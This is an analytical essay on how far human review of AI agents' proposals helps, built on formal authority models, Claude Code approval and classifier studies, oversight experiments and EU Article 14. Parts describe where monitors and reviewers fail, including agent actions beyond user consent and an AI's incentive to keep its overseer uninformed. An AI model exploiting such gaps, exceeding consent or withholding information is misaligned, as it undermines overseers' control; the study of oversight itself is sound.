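Under the main theorem, if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing at some step, the human does not lose. The theorem requires the game to be a Markov potential game, meaning that when one player changes policy and the other doesn't, the change in that player's value equals the change in a single shared function, the potential. It also requires the ask-burden assumption, which is that the part of the human's value outside the potential does not fall when the AI asks less. The proof is that if the AI gains by playing, the potential must have risen.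 The human's value changes by the same amount, plus the change in the part outside the potential, which is not negative.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, which makes the theorem almost obvious. A bias towards acting breaks the first condition. Suppose that in a single decision the AI gets a benefit b if the action goes ahead, and an overseer approves the action with probability q. At first the AI plays and the human trusts. The AI then switches to asking, the human to overseeing, the AI back to playing and the human back to trusting. In a potential game, the gains from these four switches would add up to zero because both players end where they began, but here they add up to b(1 − q).

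Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for rewards that are nearly shared. If each player's private part of the reward is at most κ per step, and the AI benefits from switching to playing, then the switch can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound equals a loss of 4κ at every step, so the guarantee is useful only when the private part is small.

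They tested the shared-reward version in two settings. In a grid world, they trained an AI to reach a goal and then placed lava on its route. The simulated human could recognise danger but corrected the AI only by picking a safe move at random. Safety violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the AI ended up asking and the human overseeing at about 28 per cent of steps.

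The other test used 144 office and household tasks with missing details, such as a request to place a first cryptocurrency trade that didn't say what to buy or how much. After training, the AI asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8 and 2.7 per cent of them, respectively. These rates show that two separately trained systems can learn when to involve each other. They are weaker evidence about human oversight, because a language model played the human. The simulation also made a risky step safe whenever the AI asked and the overseer responded, whereas a real manager might approve a proposal without reading it and so give no protection.

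## Formal authority, real authority and the cost of checking

A veto helps the manager only if she studies the AI's proposals closely enough to find their flaws, which takes time. Aghion and Tirole modelled how much a person in charge will investigate when investigating takes effort, and how often her subordinate decides in practice.

### Who investigates and who decides

In the model, a principal and an agent can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. At first the projects look identical to both. Each project would give the principal a profit and the agent a private benefit, such as easier work or useful experience. The principal gets B from her favourite project, and the agent gets b from the agent's favourite. (Here b is a payoff, not the bias.) For each side, at least one project is so bad that someone who couldn't tell the projects apart would rather do nothing than pick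 at random.

*Congruence*, written α, is the share of B that the principal gets on average when the agent's favourite project goes ahead. Similarly, the agent gets a share β of b from the principal's favourite. In the simplest case only two projects are worth considering, and α and β both equal the probability that the two sides favour the same one.

The principal and the agent each choose how hard to investigate. The agent learns every project's payoff with probability e, at a cost g_A(e), and otherwise learns nothing. The principal does the same with probability E, at a cost g_P(E). Each cost rises at an increasing rate as the probability of learning the payoffs goes up.

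If the principal has formal authority, she picks her favourite project whenever she is informed. When she isn't, she approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because it is worth αB to her on average and doing nothing is worth zero. The payoffs are

principal: E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − g_P(E)

agent: E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e).

If the agent has formal authority, it picks its own favourite when it is informed and otherwise takes the principal's suggestion:

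principal: e·αB + (1 − e)·E·B − g_P(E)

agent: e·b + (1 − e)·E·βb − g_A(e).

Each side investigates until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains. When the principal has formal authority, this gives

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E) and (1 − E)b = g_A′(e).

So the principal investigates less if the agent is well informed and congruent. The agent investigates less if the principal investigates a lot, because she uses its findings only when she has none of her own. When the agent has formal authority, the conditions become

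(1 − e)B = g_P′(E) and (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e).

When the principal gives up formal authority, the agent investigates more, because nobody can overrule it, and the principal investigates less. She gains initiative from the agent but loses control over the choice. Aghion and Tirole give a second reason to delegate: people are more willing to take a job, or will accept lower pay, if they control the decisions that matter most to them.

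### When the agent is an AI

Aghion and Tirole's formulas, written about people, also apply to a human checking a biased AI. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the AI is informed with probability 0.9, congruence is 0.95, the best payoff is 1, and checking with probability E reduces the human's payoff by E²/2. The purchasing agent's $1,000 bias causes a loss of 0.01. If a perfectly judged purchase were worth 0.2 on the same scale, that loss would be 5 per cent of its value, which would give the agent a congruence of 0.95.

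A human with formal authority checks with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145. Her payoff is

0.145 + 0.855 × 0.855 − 0.145²/2 = 0.8655.

If the AI has formal authority, her findings matter only when the AI has none, so she checks with probability 0.1 and gets

0.855 + 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.1²/2 = 0.860.

She should therefore keep the right to decide, but it is worth only 0.0055 to her. Even when she keeps it, the AI's choice goes ahead in 77 per cent of cases.

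With a human subordinate, delegating could easily be the better choice. If having formal authority made the subordinate informed 91 per cent of the time instead of 90, the principal would get 0.869 by delegating. That extra initiative is the model's main reason for delegating, and it disappears if an AI investigates just as thoroughly whoever has formal authority. A company also doesn't have to persuade an AI to take the job. If an AI does cut its investigations short, its manager can pay for a longer search.

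The value of the formal right depends mainly on congruence:

| AI informed | Congruence | Human checks | Payoff if human has formal authority | Payoff if AI has it | Value of the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.95 | 6% | 0.9423 | 0.9406 | 0.0017 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 14.5% | 0.8655 | 0.8600 | 0.0055 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 28% | 0.7592 | 0.7250 | 0.0342 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 55% | 0.6013 | 0.4550 | 0.1463 |

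When the AI is usually right, the human gains little from the right to overrule it. But congruence is an average, so a value of 0.95 could describe an AI that is slightly wrong every time or one that is disastrously wrong on rare occasions. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal may need to keep formal authority if the agent could otherwise sometimes impose very bad decisions.

Most of the benefit of checking comes from cases where the AI has found nothing. A complete investigation gains the human 0.145 on average, 0.1 from those cases and 0.045 from correcting the AI's bias. If the AI reports when it has nothing to propose, she can investigate all of those cases and only 5 per cent of its proposals. She still checks 14.5 per cent of decisions in total, but her payoff rises to 0.906, of which checking the proposals contributes only 0.001. The higher payoff depends on the AI reporting that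 it found nothing instead of proposing something plausible.

A capable AI may also have a reason to keep the human uninformed. In the model, a subordinate benefits from helping the principal investigate only if β exceeds e. If β is 0.95, an AI informed 90 per cent of the time gains by sharing what it knows at the start, but one informed 99 per cent of the time does not, because the human would mostly use the information to overrule it.

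### Overload, urgency and shared responsibility

Several things can increase a subordinate's real authority while the principal keeps the formal right. One is overload. If a principal has m subordinates and her costs depend on the total amount she investigates, her condition becomes

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(mE).

With the figures above, a human who oversees ten AI agents checks each of them only 1.45 per cent of the time.

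Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should overload its managers, adding subordinates past the point where another one would pay for itself if everyone's behaviour stayed the same. An overloaded manager can't interfere much, which gives her subordinates more reason to investigate. Promising to interfere less wouldn't have the same effect, because nobody would believe her. If the subordinates are AI agents that investigate anyway, overload has the same drawbacks without this benefit.

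Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the principal can start investigating only once she has a proposal, and the project earns nothing while she does. Ignoring discounting, she should approve without looking if

α/(1 − α) ≥ λT,

where T is how long the project will remain useful and λ is the rate at which she would initially find the answer. With a congruence of 0.95, the left side is 19. If an investigation takes an hour on average, she should immediately approve anything that will be useful for less than 19 hours. An AI agent that stops to wait for approval many times a day puts its user in this position.

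Adding reviewers can reduce the chance that anyone is informed. If two owners split the profit equally, each pays the full cost of her own investigation but gets only half the benefit, and each hopes that the other will do it. With the figures above, each checks 6.8 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one is informed is 13.1 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for a single owner.

Aghion and Tirole add that a principal can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, which preserves her subordinates' initiative in other matters. All of these results assume that a successful investigation reveals everything, but a person can read a proposal and still miss what is wrong with it.

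### What users of Claude Code approve

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for programming. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before it runs commands or changes files. In auto mode, a separate AI classifier reviews its actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of them probably just wanted something different, but the rejections suggest that people use their formal authority when they can judge the proposal.

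A controlled study provides better evidence about attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

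Adding human review to the classifier would have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

These rates affect whether the purchasing manager should keep her veto, which was worthwhile if she caught a serious fault at least once in about 130 purchases. If she catches only 13.6 per cent of serious faults, at least one purchase in 18 must contain one for the veto to be worthwhile. If she catches 5 per cent, at least about one in seven must contain one.

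The study has important limits. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it has a commercial reason to promote auto mode because it says users of the feature also get more work done. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes could not damage their own projects. They might have been more careful with code they would have to repair.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

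An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a less favourable test, in which the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to clean up some code, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic warned that auto mode should not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends such review in its August article.

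According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 cases. The prompt was uninformative in 31, for example because it showed a short command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

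### Independent studies of oversight

People can do better than the testers did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of these. It may have helped that the study described each action in plain language, showed only 18 prompts and gave participants frequent reasons to refuse.

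Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only 40 per cent of the excess actions. They chose "ask", which gave them a veto, for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. They felt about as much in control as the other participants.

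The setting may exaggerate the problem, because nobody was spending real money and some participants may have thought the lounge pass was a good idea. Yan also recruited some participants only for the group with rules, so assignment was not entirely random.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied errors that are harder to see. They gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent, whose code in some tasks had a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. They warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. For 79 per cent of the defects they missed, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager therefore can't use her reviewers' confidence to judge whether review is working.

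Participants spent longer on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants fixed more hidden defects after seeing the agent fail, but the effect was brief. They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. These numbers are small, but the pattern is similar to what Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. In the model, a principal investigates more when she thinks the agent has become less reliable, and less again when it appears to do well.

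*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. In its model, each action that an automated guard passes to a human makes the human more likely to approve the next one without thinking. Past a certain point, passing on more actions makes the system less safe. This result comes from modelling, not from an experiment with people, but the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study supports the model's main assumption.

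People may also get worse at checking over months or years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that people who use automated systems for a long time lose the skills they need to oversee them. In the model, this would raise the cost of checking. If that cost doubled, the human in the AI example would check 7.25 per cent of the time instead of 14.5. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them practise the underlying work. This is a position paper, and it doesn't test these remedies on people who supervise AI agents.

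### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able, as appropriate, to:

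- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. An agent that buys office software would probably fall outside both groups.

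The powers to override and stop a system are formal authority. An overseer who understands the system and can interpret its output can check it more easily, which can give them some real authority too. But Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors and no limit on how many decisions one person may review. It requires only that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, and a warning did little to help the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

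For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This should help if both people check the match, but two reviewers may be no better than one if each relies on the other, as in the example of the two owners.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies, including the European Commission's proposed AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require. In one study, London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode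 algorithms' recommendations to release people, which increased detention.

Green also objects that such policies create a false sense of security. A government agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. They could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval.

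The newer studies support the demand for evidence more than the general conclusion that people cannot oversee AI. Reviewers caught between 5 and 60 per cent of problems, depending on what they saw and how often someone asked them. Article 14 allows the frequency of review to vary, because it does not require a person to approve every action.

### Where to spend review

Reviews are most valuable for decisions that could do serious, irreversible damage. Suppose one AI proposal in 1,000 is disastrous and costs the company 10, while the others are worth 0.961, so that congruence is still 0.95. If all the disasters occur among the 1 per cent of proposals that are hard to reverse, a perfect check gains 1.135 on average for one of those proposals and 0.039 for any other. The gain from checking a hard-to-reverse proposal falls to 0.15 if the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent of the disasters and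 nothing else. She therefore needs few enough of these proposals to read each one properly.

In the purchasing example, these would be contracts with long lock-in periods, access to customer data or weak security. The manager should also look at purchases where the AI reports that it has no good answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recounts Microsoft's argument for asking humans only about higher-impact or uncertain actions. It also lists reviewing plans before the agent carries them out. The rejection rates in Claude Code make reviewing plans look more promising than approving each step.

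She can let the AI complete purchases that are easy to cancel and review some of them afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation. The agent acts without approval, and the principal reverses the decision only if the benefit exceeds the cost of undoing it. An automated classifier can screen the remaining actions for obvious dangers, but one built to block destructive commands would not flag a $6,000 order that should have been $5,000. A cap and an occasional sample from the purchase log would deal with such a small markup with less effort than checking each order.

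The company can test whether review works by planting faults, as Anthropic did. It could occasionally add a contract with an obvious security problem to the approval queue, block the purchase from going through, and record how often reviewers object. If they object to these contracts less often late in the day or after a long run of good proposals, the company should send them fewer proposals.

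## Dividing decisions between employees and an AI

A manager without time to review the AI's proposals could give the decisions to an employee instead. But the employee may also be biased, and may not work as hard if she expects the AI to make the final decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) study this choice in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, which adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of authority. In their version, an AI investigates in place of the principal, and the employee is the subordinate.

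### Who gets the final say

Suppose a company is choosing a supplier. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the employee's favourite is worth b to her and αB to the company, and the company's favourite is worth B to the company and βb to her. (Again, b is a payoff, not the bias.) Choosing no supplier is worth zero to both.

1. The company gives the final decision to the employee or to the AI.
2. The employee decides how hard to investigate. She learns what every supplier is worth with probability e, at a cost g(e).
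3. The AI learns the same with probability E, its capability, at no extra cost. Whichever side lacks authority can report what it found, and the other side can verify the report.
4. The side with authority chooses.

The AI always picks the company's favourite when it is informed, so in the basic version only the employee is biased. If she has authority, the payoffs are

company: e·αB + (1 − e)·E·B

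employee: e·b + (1 − e)·E·βb − g(e).

If the AI has authority, they are

company: E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB

employee: E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − g(e).

By the same reasoning as in Aghion and Tirole's model, the employee's effort satisfies (1 − βE)b = g′(e_H) when she has authority and (1 − E)b = g′(e_AI) when the AI has it, so she works less hard under AI authority. Comparing the company's two payoffs, the AI should have authority if

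(1 − E)/(1 − E/α) ≥ e_H/e_AI,

provided that E is below α. If E is at least α, the AI should always have authority over the employee.

With α = 0.9, β = 0.2, B = b = 1 and an effort cost of e²/2, the employee is fairly well aligned but gets little from the company's favourite option. Without an AI, she investigates fully and the company gets 0.90.

| AI capability | Employee's effort if she decides | Employee's effort if the AI decides | Company's payoff if she decides | Company's payoff if the AI decides |
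|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.872 | 0.776 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.860 | 0.724 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.864 | 0.744 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.884 | 0.836 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

An AI that finds the best supplier 80 per cent of the time leaves the company worse off than no AI, whoever has authority. The employee relies on it and investigates less, and the company loses more from that than it gains from the AI's findings.

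### Correcting the special case

The working paper contains an error that would reverse this conclusion. It considers effort costs of the form g(e) = e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), for which the ratio of efforts is

e_H/e_AI = ((1 − βE)/(1 − E))^(1/γ).

The working paper has the fraction upside down and raises it to the power γ. With γ = 1, the cost function in the example, its condition reduces to αβ ≤ 1. That is always true, so the AI would get authority however weak it was. The correct condition, when β is below α, is

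E ≥ (2 − β − 1/α)/(1 − β/α),

or 0.886 in the example. The AI also has to do better than having no AI, which requires E ≥ 2 − 1/α, or 0.889.

The error also reverses the role of γ. A high γ means that the employee's effort barely responds to incentives, so the company loses little by taking authority away from her. At a capability of 0.4, the AI should have authority over the employee if γ is above about 5.6. But in the working paper, Athey and colleagues conclude that γ must not be too high. In the abstract of the published version, they draw only general conclusions about effort, which do not depend on the special case.

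But if the employee is very biased (α is 0.5 or less), AI authority is best at every level of capability, because even the employee's full effort is worth little to the company.

The AI may be biased as well. Suppose its choice is worth only 0.95 to the company, which was the purchasing agent's congruence. It should then replace the employee with α = 0.9 only if its capability exceeds 0.944. The version of the purchasing agent that was informed 90 per cent of the time would not meet this threshold, but the version informed 99 per cent of the time would.

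### Why a company might prefer a worse AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who has authority and whether the company gains from improving the AI.

| Type | Who decides | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The most capable AI available |
| Unreliable | AI | An AI that finds the answer less often than it could |
| Augmentation | Employee | A more capable, less biased AI |
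| Antagonistic | Employee | An AI whose choices the employee dislikes |

An unreliable AI can be better for the company than a more capable one, most clearly when the employee cares more about the outcome. Let b be 2, with everything else as before. When the AI has authority, she investigates fully as long as its capability is at most 0.5. At 0.5, the company gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If the capability rises to 0.7, her effort falls to 0.6 and the company gets only 0.862. The AI's capability has to reach 0.944 before the company is back at 0.95.

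The company could get the same result without buying a bad AI, by switching a good one off for a random share of purchases and not telling the employee which. But once she has investigated, the company would gain by consulting the AI anyway, and if she expects that, she will work less. The company therefore has to commit to not consulting the AI on those purchases, even though its information would be useful.

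An antagonistic AI motivates the employee by making the outcome worse for her if she learns nothing. When b is 0.8, the AI's capability is 0.4 and the employee makes the decision, the company gets 0.72 without an AI and 0.768 with an unbiased one. If the AI instead picks suppliers that are worth 0.8 to the company and almost nothing to the employee, her effort rises from 0.736 to 0.80 and the company gets 0.784, even though each of the AI's choices is worse for the company than an unbiased AI's would be.

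Miller (2020) reports Susan Athey's example of a hiring manager who prefers applicants like himself. An AI trained on his past decisions would share this preference, so he could rely on it and stop reading applications. An AI without that bias would annoy him, and he would read every application so that he could argue for his favourites. His bias would still affect hiring. The company could let the AI overrule him, but then he would have less reason to read the applications.

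Deliberately weakening or biasing an AI is a drastic remedy. It looks worthwhile in the model partly because the model leaves out the obvious alternative of paying the employee for good decisions. The case for it also depends on how much people cut their effort as the AI improves.

### Do people work less when the AI is better?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates to pick people with strong mathematical ability from 44 job applications each. The applications came from an international survey that had tested its participants' numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or almost always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback. The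 main analysis covers the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI | Followed its recommendation | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The other measure of effort, the number of times they clicked to see more of an application, did not clearly differ.

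The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions between recruiters using the 75 and 85 per cent AIs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's other measure combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a ten-point scale. On that measure, recruiters with the weaker AI did about 0.2 points better, a borderline result (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit.

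Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85 per cent AI lost more than ten points of accuracy by overriding it. For a simple prediction task like this, he would remove the recruiters. He also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One group read that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some". He expects the difference in time to replicate but not the difference in accuracy.

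The results only partly fit Athey and colleagues' model. The model correctly predicts that recruiters put in less effort with the 85 per cent AI than with the 75 per cent AI. But it also predicts the most effort with no AI, and recruiters without AI spent only 20 seconds per application. A mediocre recommendation may give people something to argue with. Every recruiter also kept the final decision, so the experiment did not test how effort changes when the AI makes that decision. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) cites field evidence that people adjust their effort when an AI publicly overrules them.

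Getting people to intervene more often does not necessarily make them better at judging when to intervene. *Barriers to AI Adoption* also reports an experiment that made some workers' use of AI visible. These workers rejected more of the AI's recommendations, but they were about as accurate as if they had picked the extra rejections at random.

An AI's mistakes seem to make people pay more attention. One user told Dissanayake and colleagues that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". Others said they deliberately paid less attention when little was at stake, which may be a sensible use of their time.

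Taking the AI away may not restore effort immediately, although the 0.90 payoff without an AI is calculated as if it does. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems, about half with AI help at first. On the last three problems, which everyone did without AI, those who had started with help solved 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the others, and skipped more. A company that wants its employees to be able to take over from the AI should therefore have them do some of the work without it.

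### Dividing the work case by case

A company can divide authority between employees and an AI. For purchase amounts, the basic rule suggests giving the AI the kinds of purchase on which an employee's typical error would be more than $1,000. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) developed a way to divide yes-or-no decisions according to how confident the AI is.

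Suppose an AI puts the chance that a statement is true at x, and that its figures are calibrated, so that 70 per cent of the statements it rates at 70 per cent really are true. (A company can correct uncalibrated figures from past records.) If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing x. The company should automate the decision when

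V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and otherwise leave it to the person. Someone who used the AI's figure perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy it. Automation can therefore improve accuracy only when people misuse the figure or want something different from the company.

The shape of V also determines what the company should tell people. Suppose it describes both its 40 and its 60 per cent cases as 50 per cent. People then decide correctly with probability V(0.5), instead of the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6). If V curves upwards throughout, merging cases like this never helps, and people should see the exact figure. If better information makes people much lazier, V can curve downwards, and hiding some of the information can improve their decisions.

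The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, not on its wording or on which other cases she receives. If this holds, V captures everything relevant about her skill, laziness and errors of reasoning. A company can then estimate V once, from decisions people made while seeing the AI's figure, and use it to predict how well untried arrangements would work.

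Agarwal and colleagues had members of the American public check statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65 per cent of which were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each while seeing the AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for the AI.

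The averages combine very different cases. When the AI put the probability at 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When it put the probability below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they would have done better by copying it. Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict the accuracy of several arrangements, and tested them on new participants that September.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
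|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, seeing one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything, seeing the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest seeing its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

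All the predictions were within 1.6 points. The largest error was for people working without the AI's probability, likely because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people. The method assumes that this doesn't happen.

Splitting the decisions between employees and the AI worked better than leaving them all to either one. Once the company had split the decisions, showing employees the AI's probability added almost nothing, because they saw it only when the AI was unsure. An organisation could therefore have the AI settle the clear cases and send the rest to employees without showing them its probability.

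People worked less when they saw the AI's figure. Three measures of effort fell by 9 to 11 per cent, and people spent about 40 per cent less time when the AI was certain than when it was at 50 per cent. But this barely reduced the quality of their own information. Their main mistake was overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting people's distrust of the AI. Weakening the AI to keep people alert would therefore have made little sense for this task.

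The best division changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues kept their estimate of V and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 OpenAI model with web access. Alone, GPT-5.6 Sol is right 86.4 per cent of the time. If people saw its probability and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to an estimated 83.0 per cent. The best division still sends people 13.9 per cent of the statements, but raises accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over full automation. In 1,000 statements, people would check 139 to get about four more right. Participants took an average of 47 seconds per statement, so each extra correct answer would take nearly half an hour of work.

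Even that may overstate how well the humans did compared with the new model. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that in 12 the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous.

A company could estimate V for decisions such as whether to renew a software licence. It would sort past cases by the AI's stated confidence and compare how often the AI and the staff were right at each level. If the AI was right 90 per cent of the time at one level and staff were right 84 per cent of the time, the company would automate renewals at that level. It should use its own staff for the estimate, since amateurs checking Wikipedia may be more overconfident than experienced buyers. An earlier study found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident. The company should also weigh costly errors more heavily, which the method allows. If the AI might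 be hostile, the company could not rely on its stated confidence and would have to divide the work by groups of decisions instead.

### What to tell a biased employee

Participants in the fact-checking experiment earned more for being right, so their goals matched the designers'. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, considers an employee who has private information but whose preferences differ from the company's. The company chooses how an algorithm will report its findings. After each prediction, the company either acts on it or hands the decision to the employee, who also sees the prediction.

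Suppose each proposed purchase is either needed or not, and the company wants to be right as often as possible, so it approves a purchase if the chance that it is needed is above 50 per cent. The employee minds an unnecessary purchase one and a half times as much as a missed one, so she approves only if that chance is at least 60 per cent. Her own evidence is right 80 per cent of the time.

| Algorithm's prediction that the purchase is needed | Employee's belief if her evidence is against it | Employee's belief if her evidence is for it | Correct if the company acts on the prediction | Correct if the employee decides |
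|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 57% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 83% | 55% | 95% | 83% | 80% |
| 90% | 69% | 97% | 90% | 90% |

Xu proves that delegating strictly helps only if the employee's two possible beliefs after seeing her evidence are on opposite sides of the range where she and the company disagree, here 50 to 60 per cent. They are when the prediction is 50 per cent, so the company should use her evidence. When the prediction is 90 per cent, she approves whatever she finds, so delegating adds nothing. When it is 83 per cent, delegating does harm, because unfavourable evidence lowers her belief to 55 per cent and she rejects a purchase that the company would want.

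A better-informed employee can make this worse. If her evidence were right only 70 per cent of the time, she would approve a purchase rated at 83 per cent whatever the evidence showed, and the decision would be right 83 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent reliability, she would follow her evidence and reject some purchases that the company would approve, so the decision would be right only 80 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent reliability, the figure rises to 90 per cent, because the company would also reject the purchases she rejects. The company can avoid the dip by deciding on those purchases itself, unless it must always let her decide.

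Xu concludes that requiring humans to make decisions can reduce accuracy. Xu gives Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as an example of a rule that does this, but the Article does not require humans to make the decisions themselves.

The most informative algorithm isn't always the best one either. Suppose 40 per cent of proposed purchases are needed, and the algorithm can at best sort them into two groups, one with a 25 per cent chance of being needed and the other with a 90 per cent chance. If it reports this faithfully, the company's decisions are right 78.5 per cent of the time. Without the algorithm, the employee follows her own evidence and is right 80 per cent of the time. The faithful report does worse because, when it puts the chance at 25 per cent, even favourable evidence raises it to only 57 per cent, so she ignores her own evidence.

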